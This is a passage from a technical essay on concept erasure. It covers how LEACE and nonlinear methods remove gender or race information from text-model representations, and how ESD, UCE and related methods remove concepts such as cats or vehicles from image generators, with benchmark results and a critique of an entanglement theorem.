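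Now suppose that the averages differ. Start a logistic regression at the best constant predictor, where w = 0 and the predicted probability is p, the share of women in the data. The slope of the expected loss with respect to w is

E[(p − Z)X] = p(E[X] − E[X | Z = 1]) = −Cov(X, Z)

If the women's average differs from the overall average, this slope isn't zero, and a small change to w lowers the loss. The constant predictor therefore wasn't the best linear one. The last step of the equation also gives a third version of the condition, that every number in the vector has zero covariance with the label.

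### The LEACE formula

Plenty of edits would bring the covariance to zero, including one that replaces every vector with zeros. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared change, among all edits that apply a linear map and add a constant. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

It is easiest to read from the right:

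- x − E[X] is the vector measured from the overall average.
- W "whitens" it, which means that it stretches and mixes the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. It is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of X.
- P keeps only the part that lies along directions that covary with the label. Formally, it is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ, where Σ is the covariance between X and Z.
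- W⁺ undoes the whitening.

The formula then subtracts the result from x. With two labels there is only one direction to remove, and if the covariance matrix of X (call it S) has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀS⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [cᵀS⁻¹c]

Here c is the covariance between X and Z, which points from the men's average toward the women's. The numerator of the fraction is an ordinary linear regression's prediction of the label, minus the label's mean. So LEACE moves each biography's representation parallel to the line between the two averages, by an amount that depends on how female or male the regression predicts it to be.

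Whitening matters because the coordinates are correlated. Suppose the vector has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, with mean 0, variances 2 and 1, and covariance 1, and only x₁ differs on average between women and men. Setting x₁ to zero would remove the covariance with gender. LEACE also removes it, but by replacing x₁ with x₂, which is the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂. The average squared change is 2 for setting x₁ to zero and 1 for LEACE, because LEACE keeps the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts.

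LEACE left logistic regression no better than chance at predicting gender from BERT's vectors for the Bias in Bios dataset, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between the profession classifier's accuracy for women and for men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and the gap's correlation with the share of women in the profession fell to 0.392. These results were the standard in 2023, but newer methods have since improved on them.

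When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors in that experiment, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. About two thirds of the improvement in fairness had disappeared, even though linear classifiers still couldn't detect gender.

### Four points that LEACE leaves alone

A pair of socks can be represented by two numbers, one for the color of the left sock and one for the right, with 1 for black and −1 for white. The category of matching pairs then has two members, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two non-members, (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

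The members and the non-members each have mean (0, 0), so the covariance with the label is zero, P is zero, and LEACE returns all four points unchanged. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for both members and −1 for both non-members, so a classifier that multiplies the coordinates recovers the concept perfectly.

No single attribute distinguishes matching pairs of socks from mismatched ones. Half of each group has a black left sock, and the two kinds of matching pair differ in both socks. Matching pairs also have the same prototype as mismatched pairs, so a prototype rule performs at chance, while the exemplar rule does better. LEACE makes the prototypes of two categories coincide but doesn't change whatever depends on the individual instances.

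Matching socks have a short, exact definition, which is that both are the same color, yet linear erasure does not remove the concept at all. LEACE removes the linear traces of gender without any definition. A definition therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of erasure.

The guarantee also leaves room for some linear classifiers to beat chance. The linear rule "member if x₁ + x₂ > 1" gets three of the four points right, while a constant guess gets two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because the number of errors isn't a convex loss. Logistic loss is convex, so a logistic regression trained on the four points would still learn nothing.

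Ravfogel and colleagues use a similar picture, with a cluster of data in each quadrant, to show how the concept can leak in practice. A linear classifier with four classes can learn which quadrant a point is in, and a second linear classifier can then read the label off the quadrant. Both classifiers compute linear scores, but choosing the first classifier's highest-scoring class is a nonlinear step. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with two classes can't leak the concept this way.

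They then trained classifiers with four to eight classes specifically to leak gender from BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios, after RLACE, an earlier linear method, had removed gender from them. These classifiers recovered almost all the gender information. In the two-class experiments, however, ordinary classifiers that distinguished one profession from another leaked much less than classifiers trained to leak.

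Linear erasure might still be enough if networks mostly store features along directions. Belrose and colleagues give some evidence for this from parts of speech. They applied LEACE at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B to remove the linear traces of categories such as noun and verb. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, but stayed at 0.69 when they removed random directions instead. The model evidently relied heavily on what LEACE had removed.

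But a network can rely on a linear trace and still hold nonlinear ones. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to vectors for photographs of faces, then tried to recover 85 combinations of attributes. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged about 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

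### Guarding against nonlinear predictors

Adding the product of each point's two coordinates as a third coordinate and running LEACE on all three doesn't fix the four-point example. LEACE deletes the third coordinate but leaves the first two, so an attacker can multiply them to recover it.

Kernel methods do the same with a much larger set of extra features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that these methods have the same weakness, because they protect only against predictors that are linear in the chosen features. On Bias in Bios, the best earlier method of any kind still let predictors identify gender with accuracy 8 points above chance from BERT's ordinary vectors, and 14 points above chance from the vectors of a BERT model further trained on professions.

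A stronger goal is statistical independence, where the edited vectors have exactly the same distribution for women and men. Then no predictor of any kind can use the vectors to predict gender better than guessing. Replacing the vectors with random noise would meet this goal, so the difficulty is to keep as much of the other information as possible.

*Fundamental Limits* derives the maximum information about the original vector that can survive the removal of gender, for an idealized case with finitely many possible vectors, none of which occurs for both men and women. The maximum is H(X | Z), the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once the gender is known. Suppose men's vectors are x₁ (70% of the time) and x₂ (30%), and women's are x₃ (70%) and x₄ (30%). An edit can send x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another. The output is then independent of gender, and someone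 who knows both the output and the gender can work out the original vector. A fixed rule that gives each vector one output can reach the maximum only if the two groups have the same probabilities in some order. If they don't, for example because the women's vectors are split evenly, the paper's method sends some vectors to outputs chosen partly at random and loses information.

Real biographies don't meet these conditions. If no vector can occur in both groups, every vector identifies the person's gender with certainty, but a short biography may not contain enough information for that. The method also has to estimate the probabilities from samples. Still, on GloVe, an older set of vectors for English words, it left less gender information than competing methods and kept about as much of the other information as other nonlinear methods.

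Akbari and colleagues train a network to edit the vectors, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) as a penalty. When the two labels are equally common, HSIC is proportional to the average similarity between items with the same label minus the average similarity between items with different labels. With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent.

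If each mismatch between two of the four points multiplies their similarity by 0.2, items with the same label have an average similarity of (1 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.52, counting each item's similarity to itself. Items with different labels have an average similarity of 0.2. HSIC uses this difference of 0.32 to detect the concept that LEACE missed, by comparing individual items much as in exemplar theory.

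Their method, Obliviator, brings accuracy on gender close to chance even for nonlinear classifiers, but it can also make professions considerably harder to predict. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) measured this loss on BERT in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. With gender near chance, accuracy on professions fell from about 80% on the unedited vectors to about 56%, or to 61% if Obliviator had the profession labels. The loss depends on the model, and Akbari and colleagues found only a mild one on vectors from DeepSeek, a more capable language model, when they used the profession labels. They take this as a sign that much of the trade-off comes from how a given model mixes gender with profession.

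Simai and colleagues divide the work differently. One network, the encoder, turns the original vector into a code. Another, the decoder, receives the code and the gender label and has to rebuild the original vector. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(code, label)

where λ sets the strength of the erasure. Since the decoder gets the gender separately, the code doesn't need to carry it, but it has to carry everything else. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of gender, the code provably keeps as much information about the original as any gender-free code could. On BERT, this preserved about 74% accuracy on professions with gender accuracy at about 56%, where labeling everyone a man would score 53.7%.

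The proof assumes that each vector combines gender with a remainder that is independent of gender. In Bias in Bios, the remainder includes the person's profession, which is not independent of gender. That dependence is why people wanted to erase gender. Simai and colleagues called the assumption idealized and simulated what happens when it fails. Erasure still worked, but the code gradually lost the part of the remainder that was tied to the concept.

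The proof also describes an ideal code, which training may not reach. Simai and colleagues tested 20 separate samples of tweets labeled by race for statistical independence. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never found a remaining connection, but with 5,000 it found one in 13 of the 20 samples. A classifier that labels each tweet by its nearest stored neighbors got 57.3% right on the same data, where chance is 50.1%.

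Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that blocking every nonlinear predictor would ruin the vectors unless the eraser's designers knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a vector could contain gender in encrypted form, which an eraser could not find and so could not remove. The newer results are consistent with this conjecture. They show that an eraser can defeat, or nearly defeat, the attackers that researchers have tried. This is weaker than LEACE's proof, which covers every linear predictor on the data used to fit it.

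### Leakage within a profession

A small example suggests why the gap in BERT's profession classifier grew again after refitting. Suppose there are equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons. A score that depends only on profession gives every nurse 1 and every surgeon 0, so women average 0.8 and men 0.2. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. One way to equalize them is to subtract 0.3 from every woman's score and add 0.3 to every man's.

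| | Profession only | After equalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.7 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.3 |
| Female surgeon | 0 | −0.3 |
| Male surgeon | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average for women | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average for men | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The overall averages now match, but within each profession men score 0.6 higher than women. The "erased" score is enough to identify a nurse's gender with certainty, even though the original score carried no information about it.

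He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable when a two-way task label, such as profession, is associated with a two-way attribute, such as gender. The covariance between the vector and the attribute is the sum of two parts. The first is the average covariance within the task groups, and the second comes from differences between the groups in both their average vectors and their shares of the attribute. Global erasure makes the total zero. If the groups still have different average vectors, the second part isn't zero, so the first must cancel it. The vector must then still covary with gender within at least one profession.

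That fits the BERT result, since the fairness gap compares women and men within the same profession, where LEACE guarantees nothing. This may not fully explain the result, because Bias in Bios has 28 professions and He and colleagues tested images instead of text.

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. After LEACE, attackers who knew the diagnosis could still identify patients with tubes at an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. Even a linear attacker reached 0.606. A common check would have missed this, because a linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem implies.

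Erasure also reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues propose a variant that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis instead of overall. It raised the AUROC for the diagnosis back to 0.865, with about the same leakage as LEACE within each diagnosis (0.767). They deliberately give up the global guarantee, reasoning that anyone who knows the diagnosis can already make a good guess about the tube.

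Full independence doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose you flip a coin to choose the color of each of two socks, then write a note recording only whether they match. The note is independent of the right sock's color, but anyone who has seen the left sock can use the note to work out the color of the right one.

### What the labels decide

Line 2 of the pessimist's argument is that a developer must list a concept's attributes to specify it fully. None of these methods uses such a list. LEACE requires the covariance between vectors and labels, and HSIC requires information about which items share a label. Someone with no idea what gender is could run either one on a labeled dataset. The labeled examples stand in for the concept's extension, and they are enough, so lacking a definition doesn't by itself make a concept impossible to erase.

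The result then depends on the labels. Random mistakes do little harm to LEACE. If annotators flip 10% of the labels at random, the covariance shrinks to 80% but keeps its direction, and with enough data LEACE computes the same edit as before. Mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm, and they are likely, since McCloskey and Glucksberg's students wavered mostly on borderline items. If annotators of violence consistently left out riots, LEACE would equalize the average representations of texts labeled violent and all other texts, with riots counted among the others.

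The race labels on the tweets distinguish African-American English from Standard American English. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are proxies for race, based on dialect rather than on what people said about themselves. A Black author who tweets in standard English therefore counts as a non-member, and a perfect score on this benchmark would mean that a method had erased a difference between dialects.

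The choice of examples also affects what is erased. Akbari and colleagues varied the balance of the tweets so that, at one setting, 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in standard English. Erasing race removed more information about sentiment as the sample became more lopsided. The race label in such a sample is partly a label for happiness, and an eraser given only vectors and race labels cannot separate the two.

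Even with perfect labels, these methods change only the vectors, not BERT itself, so anyone who still has the original biography can run it through BERT again and recover the gender.

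## Removing cats from an image generator

Developers usually remove cats from an image generator by changing its weights. Unlike LEACE, which needs labeled examples, the two standard methods for images need only the concept's name. Both date from 2023, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses them as baselines.

### Training the model away from a word

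*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). ESD trains negative guidance into the network's weights, so someone who downloads them can't undo the erasure by switching off a filter.

The method uses two copies of the model, one that stays frozen and one that training changes. Each of the 1,000 training steps works like this:

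1. The edited copy starts drawing "cat" from random noise and stops partway.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt "cat" and once with no prompt.
3. The program combines the two predictions into a target that points away from cats.
4. An update moves the edited copy's own prediction for "cat" closer to the target.

The target is

ε*(z) − η · [ε*(z, c) − ε*(z)]

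where z is the unfinished picture, c is the prompt, ε* is the frozen copy's prediction and η sets the strength. The loss, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes it out, is the squared distance between this target and the edited copy's prediction. The bracket contains whatever the word "cat" adds. With η at 1, the target is as far from the no-prompt prediction as the original cat prediction was, but in the opposite direction.

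Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a change in the probability of each image x:

P(x) ∝ P*(x) / P*(c | x)^η

Here P*(c | x) is the probability that the frozen model implicitly assigns to the description "cat", given the image. With η at 1, the probability of generating an image that is 90% likely to be a cat falls ninefold relative to that of an image that is 10% likely to be one. This resembles the prototype account's prediction that the clearest cases are removed first. But c is a description, so a picture of the kind usually captioned "British Shorthair" might count as less of a "cat" just because of that wording.

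Every training picture starts from the prompt "cat", and every update adjusts the model's prediction for that prompt. No step uses the word "kitten", so any change in how the model draws kittens is a side effect of changing weights that the two prompts share.

The side effects depend on which weights the developer trains. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. It removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him. ESD-u changes the other layers, which contribute to a car's appearance even when the prompt doesn't contain the word "car". It also removes Van Gogh's style from images generated in other artists' styles.

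Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-u on ten kinds of object. On average, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the other nine. ESD-u was least effective at erasing churches, for which accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. In some pictures it removed the crosses but not the churches, much as the dual theory would suggest.

### Redirecting a word

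Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do without training. Their method, UCE, makes a single change to cross-attention, which multiplies each word's vector by two matrices. One produces keys, which determine the parts of the picture that draw on the word, and the other produces values, which determine what those parts receive. For each of the two, UCE replaces the old matrix W₀ with the matrix W that minimizes

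Σ ‖Wc − W₀a‖² + Σ ‖Wp − W₀p‖²

The first sum covers the erased words c, each paired with an anchor a, so that "cat" produces what its anchor used to produce. The second covers the words p that should behave as before. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula solves it exactly. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), the edit works on any architecture whose cross-attention uses matrices like these.

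With one erased word, and a general penalty λ on changing the matrix instead of a list of words to keep, the solution treats any word x as

x + [(c · x) / (c · c + λ)] · (a − c)

Every word moves some of the way from "cat" toward the anchor, in proportion to its vector's overlap with the vector for "cat". If all the vectors have length 1 and λ is 0.1, "cat" itself gets 91% of the shift, a word with an overlap of 0.8 gets 73%, and a word with an overlap of 0.3 gets 27%. This gradient comes entirely from the text encoder, since the formula contains no information about which cats are typical.

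On the same ten objects, UCE cut recognition of the erased object to 2.6% and left recognition of the other nine at 79.8%. Recognition of churches fell to 8.4%. These scores look clearly better than ESD's, but UCE may have removed only the connection to the word "church" and left the model able to generate churches.

### Kittens, tigers and panthers

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark that tests what else disappears when a concept is erased. It contains over 100 concepts and covers four relations between an erased concept and its neighbors: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same broader category (goldfish and guppy), and things people mention in pairs (sun and moon).

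They tested five methods on Stable Diffusion, with at least ten prompts per concept and ten pictures per prompt. They then used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, to check whether each picture showed what the prompt described. Efficacy is CLIP's accuracy on the erased concept, generality is its accuracy on paraphrases and subtypes, and sensitivity is its accuracy on neighboring concepts. Despite their names, efficacy and generality should be low after a successful erasure, while sensitivity should be high.

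These are the results for erasing "cat":

| Prompt | Before erasure | ESD | UCE | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Kitten | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Tabby | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| British Shorthair | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Lynx | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
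| Tiger | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Panther | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The original model already scored lower on British Shorthairs and panthers than on cats, so their scores after erasure should be compared with their own scores before it. After ESD, British Shorthairs kept 52% of their original score and panthers kept 50%, although erasing cats should have removed British Shorthairs and left panthers intact. Pictures of houses and hot air balloons still scored 1.00 after every method, so all the damage was to concepts close to cats.

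UCE appears to damage neighboring concepts the least, but it fails to remove almost half the cats. CLIP scores also don't capture all of the damage. Eleven people compared pictures of neighboring concepts from the original model and from models edited with UCE, and they judged the original model's pictures better overall and less distorted.

Receler has the opposite problem, removing nearly all the cats, including kittens and tabbies, but also 73% of the tigers and 87% of the lynxes. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes Receler as building on ESD and adding adversarial prompts, which training adjusts until they bring the erased concept back. Small extra layers after each cross-attention layer then learn to resist those prompts. A further penalty is meant to confine the edit to the parts of the picture where the concept appears.

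The method's own paper, *Receler* (2023), reports good locality, meaning that pictures of other things stay close to the originals. Its examples come from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten broad classes such as airplane, frog and truck. CIFAR-10 includes cats but no tigers or lynxes, which may explain the disagreement. A method can pass a locality test on these classes and still alter pictures of tigers when it removes cats.

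### Typical cats or familiar words?

ESD's scores rise from "cat" to "kitten" to "tabby" to "British Shorthair", which looks like a typicality gradient, with the best examples disappearing first. But Amara and colleagues didn't collect typicality ratings, and a kitten isn't obviously a better example of a cat than an adult tabby.

The order also changes with the method. UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn remove a larger share of tabbies than of kittens. AdvUnlearn removes four fifths of the tabbies but leaves 87% of the kittens. All five methods edited the same original model, so if the gradient simply reflected how typical each kind of cat is in that model, the order should be roughly the same each time.

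Perhaps the words themselves explain it. None of the three subtypes contains the word "cat", so literal overlap can't account for differences between them, but the benchmark's goats and seals allow a better test because all their subtypes do contain the erased word. After ESD erased "goat", Nubian goats kept 41% of their original score, Cashmere goats 53% and Boer goats 29%. Those figures are no lower overall than the ones for kittens, tabbies and British Shorthairs. After ESD erased "seal", fur seals fell from 0.95 to 0.53, but plain "seal" rose from 0.53 to 0.68. (The word also means a wax stamp and a rubber gasket, which may be why the original model scored so badly on it.)

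Erasure can also spread between descriptions with few words in common. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, including "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris", then generated 100 pictures with each edited model from prompts that named the tower. The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. They conclude that ESD responds to the meaning of the words, although the erasure was only partial.

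So literal word overlap is too simple an explanation. Similarity between the words' vectors is more plausible, and it would link the gradient to how often each word appears in the training data. Captions presumably use "kitten" often and in similar contexts to "cat", which would give the two words similar vectors. "British Shorthair" is rarer, so its vector might be further from that of "cat". Typicality predicts the same order if common kinds of cat are also the ones people consider typical.

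To separate the explanations, someone would have to find cats for which they predict different results. A moggy, the British term for an ordinary mixed-breed cat, is about as typical as a cat can be, but the word is rare. A Sphynx is hairless and a poor example of a cat, but its name probably appears in many captions. Erasing "cat" should remove moggies more thoroughly than Sphynxes if typicality matters, and the reverse if caption frequency matters. The original model would have to draw both well. A cleaner but more expensive test would train a small image generator on an invented category, with every subtype's name appearing equally often and only the typicality of the pictures varying.

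### Cars after "vehicle" is gone

Tests on broader categories give stronger evidence that these methods mostly erase words. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) sorted 79 everyday objects into 11 categories such as vehicle, animal and food. They combined the objects with sizes, colors and materials to make 5,056 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". Then they erased each category's name with six methods, including ESD and UCE, and prompted the edited models with the objects in that category.

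Before erasure, 95.7% of the pictures that should have shown a vehicle did. After "vehicle" was erased, between 91.6% and 95.4% still did, depending on the method. In seven of the eleven categories, more than 80% of the pictures still showed a member of the erased category with every method. Erasure worked best for kitchen items and indoor items, but more than half of those pictures still showed a member of the erased category.

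Cars are excellent examples of vehicles, so deleting a prototype of vehicles should have affected them strongly, but the average for vehicles hardly changed. This is evidence against typicality as the main explanation, at least for broad categories. It also suggests that erasing the word "violence" might do little to prevent images of a bar fight when a prompt requests one.

A developer who erases "vehicle" presumably wants cars gone too, even without naming them, because a car is a vehicle in ordinary English. *CRCE* (2025) similarly describes a key limitation of ESD: it targets one concept without accounting for related ones.

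A developer could instead list the concept's members and erase those. Saha and colleagues tried this with the word "couch" and 63 longer phrases, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing them all at once still left couches in the pictures. Erasing them one after another worked better, although two methods still produced couch-like objects. Erasing the "teddy bear" phrases one by one removed the bears with every method. These lists were easy to write because every phrase contains the target's name, but a list for violence would need phrases that don't mention violence.

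Erasing an object also made the attributes requested for it appear more often on other objects. When a prompt asked for one object with an attribute and a second object without it, the second object acquired the attribute in about 35% of pictures before the first object was erased and in 52% to 61% afterward. For example, when asked for a wooden bench and a bird, a model with benches erased drew a wooden bird.

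### Siblings and parents

A name alone covers too little or too much, so some researchers also give the eraser information about how the concept relates to others. *SELECT* chooses the anchor more carefully and adds a list of nearby concepts to protect. It looks for siblings, which share the target's parent category but differ from it in its "defining attributes".

No step requires anyone to write the attributes down, although that description sounds like the classical account. A language model proposes siblings for the target, and a second language model discards those that most strongly bring to mind things people associate with the target. The method then substitutes each remaining sibling for the target's name in ordinary prompts and uses the one that leaves the most natural sentences as the anchor. The next-best siblings go on the list to protect.

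For "cat", the anchor is the sibling concept "dog", and the protected animals are raccoons, lions, tigers, bears and wolves. This setup removed all the cats, while accuracy on neighboring animals stayed at 99.6%. With the same underlying erasure method, using an empty prompt as the anchor left 85% of the cats, and using "ground" left 92%.

Prompts using synonyms for "cat" still produced cats 7% of the time, but two of the three synonyms, "domestic cat" and "house cat", contain the word "cat". If all the failures came from the third, "feline", then that prompt produced cats 21% of the time. EraseBench's "kitten" and "British Shorthair" would be a harder test, as would checking whether the model can still draw a related animal missing from the protected list, such as a lynx.

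An experiment on ten targets helps explain why sibling anchors work. Anchors that overlap with the target, such as "kitten" for "cat", reduced the model's response to the target by only 4%. Unrelated anchors, such as "chair", reduced it by 25% but damaged neighboring concepts the most. Siblings reduced it by 16% and did half as much damage as unrelated anchors. They also reduced the response more than generic anchors such as "animal", and did less damage.

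The results also suggest that narrow categories are easier to erase than broad ones. The two fixed anchors left 97.5% and 74.5% of dogs, but only 17.5% and 8% of corgis. *SELECT* attributes this partly to where erasure acts in the network. The researchers copied one edited cross-attention layer at a time into the original model and measured how much of the target disappeared. A few layers accounted for most of the erasure of "corgi", while the effect for "dog" was spread across more layers. Across 100 objects, more anchors failed when the effect was more spread out, though the correlation was modest (0.32).

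Protecting neighboring concepts can work against erasure. When Amara and colleagues added tigers, panthers and other lookalikes to the retain set, pictures of those animals improved, but the erased cats gradually came back. *SELECT* seems to avoid this problem for cats. However, *SELECT* acknowledges that sibling concepts can conflict when a developer erases many related ones. For example, the anchor for "dog" is "cat", so a developer who wants to remove both needs a different approach.

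Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) use parent concepts instead in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*. Their starting point is that erasing enough celebrities from a model also makes it worse at drawing people in general. Similarly, erasing 100 artists with UCE did little harm to ordinary pictures, but erasing 500 ruined them.

Their method uses a language model to sort the targets into groups, each under one parent. Jays, macaws and bald eagles go under "bird", and one shared set of new weights erases the whole group. Training reduces the attention between each target's name and the parts of the picture where the target appears, and uses ordinary diffusion training for the rest of the picture.

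To protect the parent, they write the change to a weight matrix W as a product AB, so that an input h produces

(W + AB)h = Wh + ABh

They fix B before training so that it gives zero or nearly zero for inputs that represent "bird", and train only A. ABh then stays near zero for those inputs whatever A becomes, so the model responds to "bird" much as before.

This guarantee covers the parent concept, including what the model draws when asked for it. If a developer erased robins and sparrows but left "bird" unchanged, a request for a bird would probably still produce something like a robin, because typical birds look like that. The hierarchy also gives each target only one parent. This works for a macaw, but a developer who classifies screwdrivers as weapons instead of tools protects the wrong parent.

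## Removing horses when horses and donkeys share a representation

When Amara and colleagues protected tigers and panthers, the erased cats gradually came back. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that better engineering can't remove this conflict between erasing a concept and protecting similar ones. They say an image generator's representations of horses and donkeys overlap, so any edit thorough enough to remove horses must also disturb donkeys. They offer a theorem about how large that disturbance must be.

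A thorough edit has to prevent the model from generating horses even when the prompt doesn't name them. For example, an image of "a jockey at the racetrack" would usually include a horse, although the prompt doesn't contain the word. Given prompts like this, the original Stable Diffusion generated horses 75.5% of the time, and it still did so 33.5% of the time after ESD had erased "horse".

### Measuring the overlap

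A concept's activation region is defined at one layer of the network and one step of the drawing process. Wang and colleagues mostly use a cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion v1.4, at step 25 of 50. Each prompt produces a vector of activations there. The region contains the vectors from all prompts whose pictures contain the concept, as judged by a yes-or-no "oracle". Because these scattered points have no volume, the region also includes everything within a distance ρ of any of them.

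The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

κ = (volume of the target's region that other concepts' regions cover) / (volume of the target's region)

Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so the paper estimates κ from samples. It uses 50 prompts per concept, which are the same across concepts except for the concept word, as in "a horse in a field" and "a donkey in a field". The estimate is the share of horse activations that lie close to an activation from a neighboring concept, where "close" means no further apart than two horse activations typically are. Each target has ten candidate neighbors, and a program keeps those whose average activation is near the target's.

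Horse has a κ of 0.81, and its neighbors are pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra and mule. Castle has a κ of only 0.27, although it has six neighbors (fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor and cathedral). Dog, bear and cat have κ values of 0.89, 0.82 and 0.77. The gap between horse and castle depends on the step, however, and at step 10 castle has a κ of 0.77, almost the same as horse's 0.80.

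If κ were 1, the target would have no region of its own to delete. A concept held together by family resemblance can avoid this even when other concepts share every one of its attributes, because κ compares whole activations rather than single attributes. In the category ABC, BCD, CDA and DAB, every letter also appeared in an outsider once BIJ and CKL were added. But any two members share two letters, while no outsider shares more than one with any member, so the same estimate would give a κ of 0. The category therefore still has a region of its own, which an edit that responds to combinations of attributes could remove.

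Concepts with definitions can overlap too. A mule is by definition the offspring of a male donkey and a female horse, yet mules alone cover 22% of the horse activations.

### The lower bound

The theorem uses two definitions:

- An edit is ε-robust if, for every possible prompt, the edited model produces a picture containing the target with probability at most ε.
- An edit achieves γ-preservation if it moves the activations of prompts for other concepts by less than γ on average, with each of those concepts counting equally.

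It also makes two assumptions:

- The probability that a picture contains a given concept changes by at most L times the distance between two activations, whether the distance comes from changing the prompt or from editing the model.
- Any ε-robust edit moves every activation in the target's region by at least some amount Δ, which is greater than zero.

The theorem then says that an ε-robust edit moves the activations of the other concepts by at least κΔ on average, and consequently that

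γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

With the same ε and L, the floor for other concepts is three times as high when the target is horse as when it is castle. Wang and colleagues estimate L at about 0.174 by varying prompts. If ε is 0.05, an edit has to move horse activations by at least 0.95 / 0.174, or about 5.5, and the floor for other concepts is 4.4 for horse and 1.5 for castle. Whenever κ is above zero, an edit that erases the target perfectly (ε = 0) cannot preserve other concepts perfectly (γ = 0).

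The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Before the edit, a prompt in the horse region produces a horse with probability 1, and afterward with probability at most ε. By the assumption about L, its activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε) / L.
2. Other concepts occupy a share κ of the horse region, so some of their prompts land there too, and the edit moves those prompts just as far.
3. Averaging over the prompts for other concepts gives the bound.

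Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument. κ is the share of the *horse region* that other concepts cover, but the step requires the share of the *other concepts' prompts* that land in the horse region. The full proof assumes that the second share is at least as large as the first, which is hard to believe. The paper's classifier has 65 labels, so there are 64 concepts besides horse, and only seven of them are neighbors. If overlap with the rest is negligible, as the paper finds, at most 11% of the other concepts' prompts can land in the horse region, not 81%. Averaging over only the seven neighbors makes more sense, but even then, if all the regions have the same volume, the share is only about 50%, the average of the seven separate overlaps.

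A further problem is that nearby activations don't have to move together. Suppose every horse prompt sits at 0 on a line and every donkey prompt sits at 1. Let L be 1, so that the probability of drawing a horse falls from 1 at the horse prompts to 0 at the donkey prompts. With ρ set to 2, the horse region runs from −2 to 2 and the donkey region from −1 to 3, so κ is 0.75. According to the theorem, erasing horses completely must move the donkeys by at least 0.75. But an edit could move the horse prompts from 0 to 1 and leave the donkeys where they are. The model would then draw donkeys for horse prompts and still draw them normally for donkey prompts.

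The proof's argument "by continuity" doesn't exclude this case, because an edit can move activations less and less as they approach the donkeys. The theorem needs the additional assumption that an edit moves everything in the overlap at least as far as it has to move the horses.

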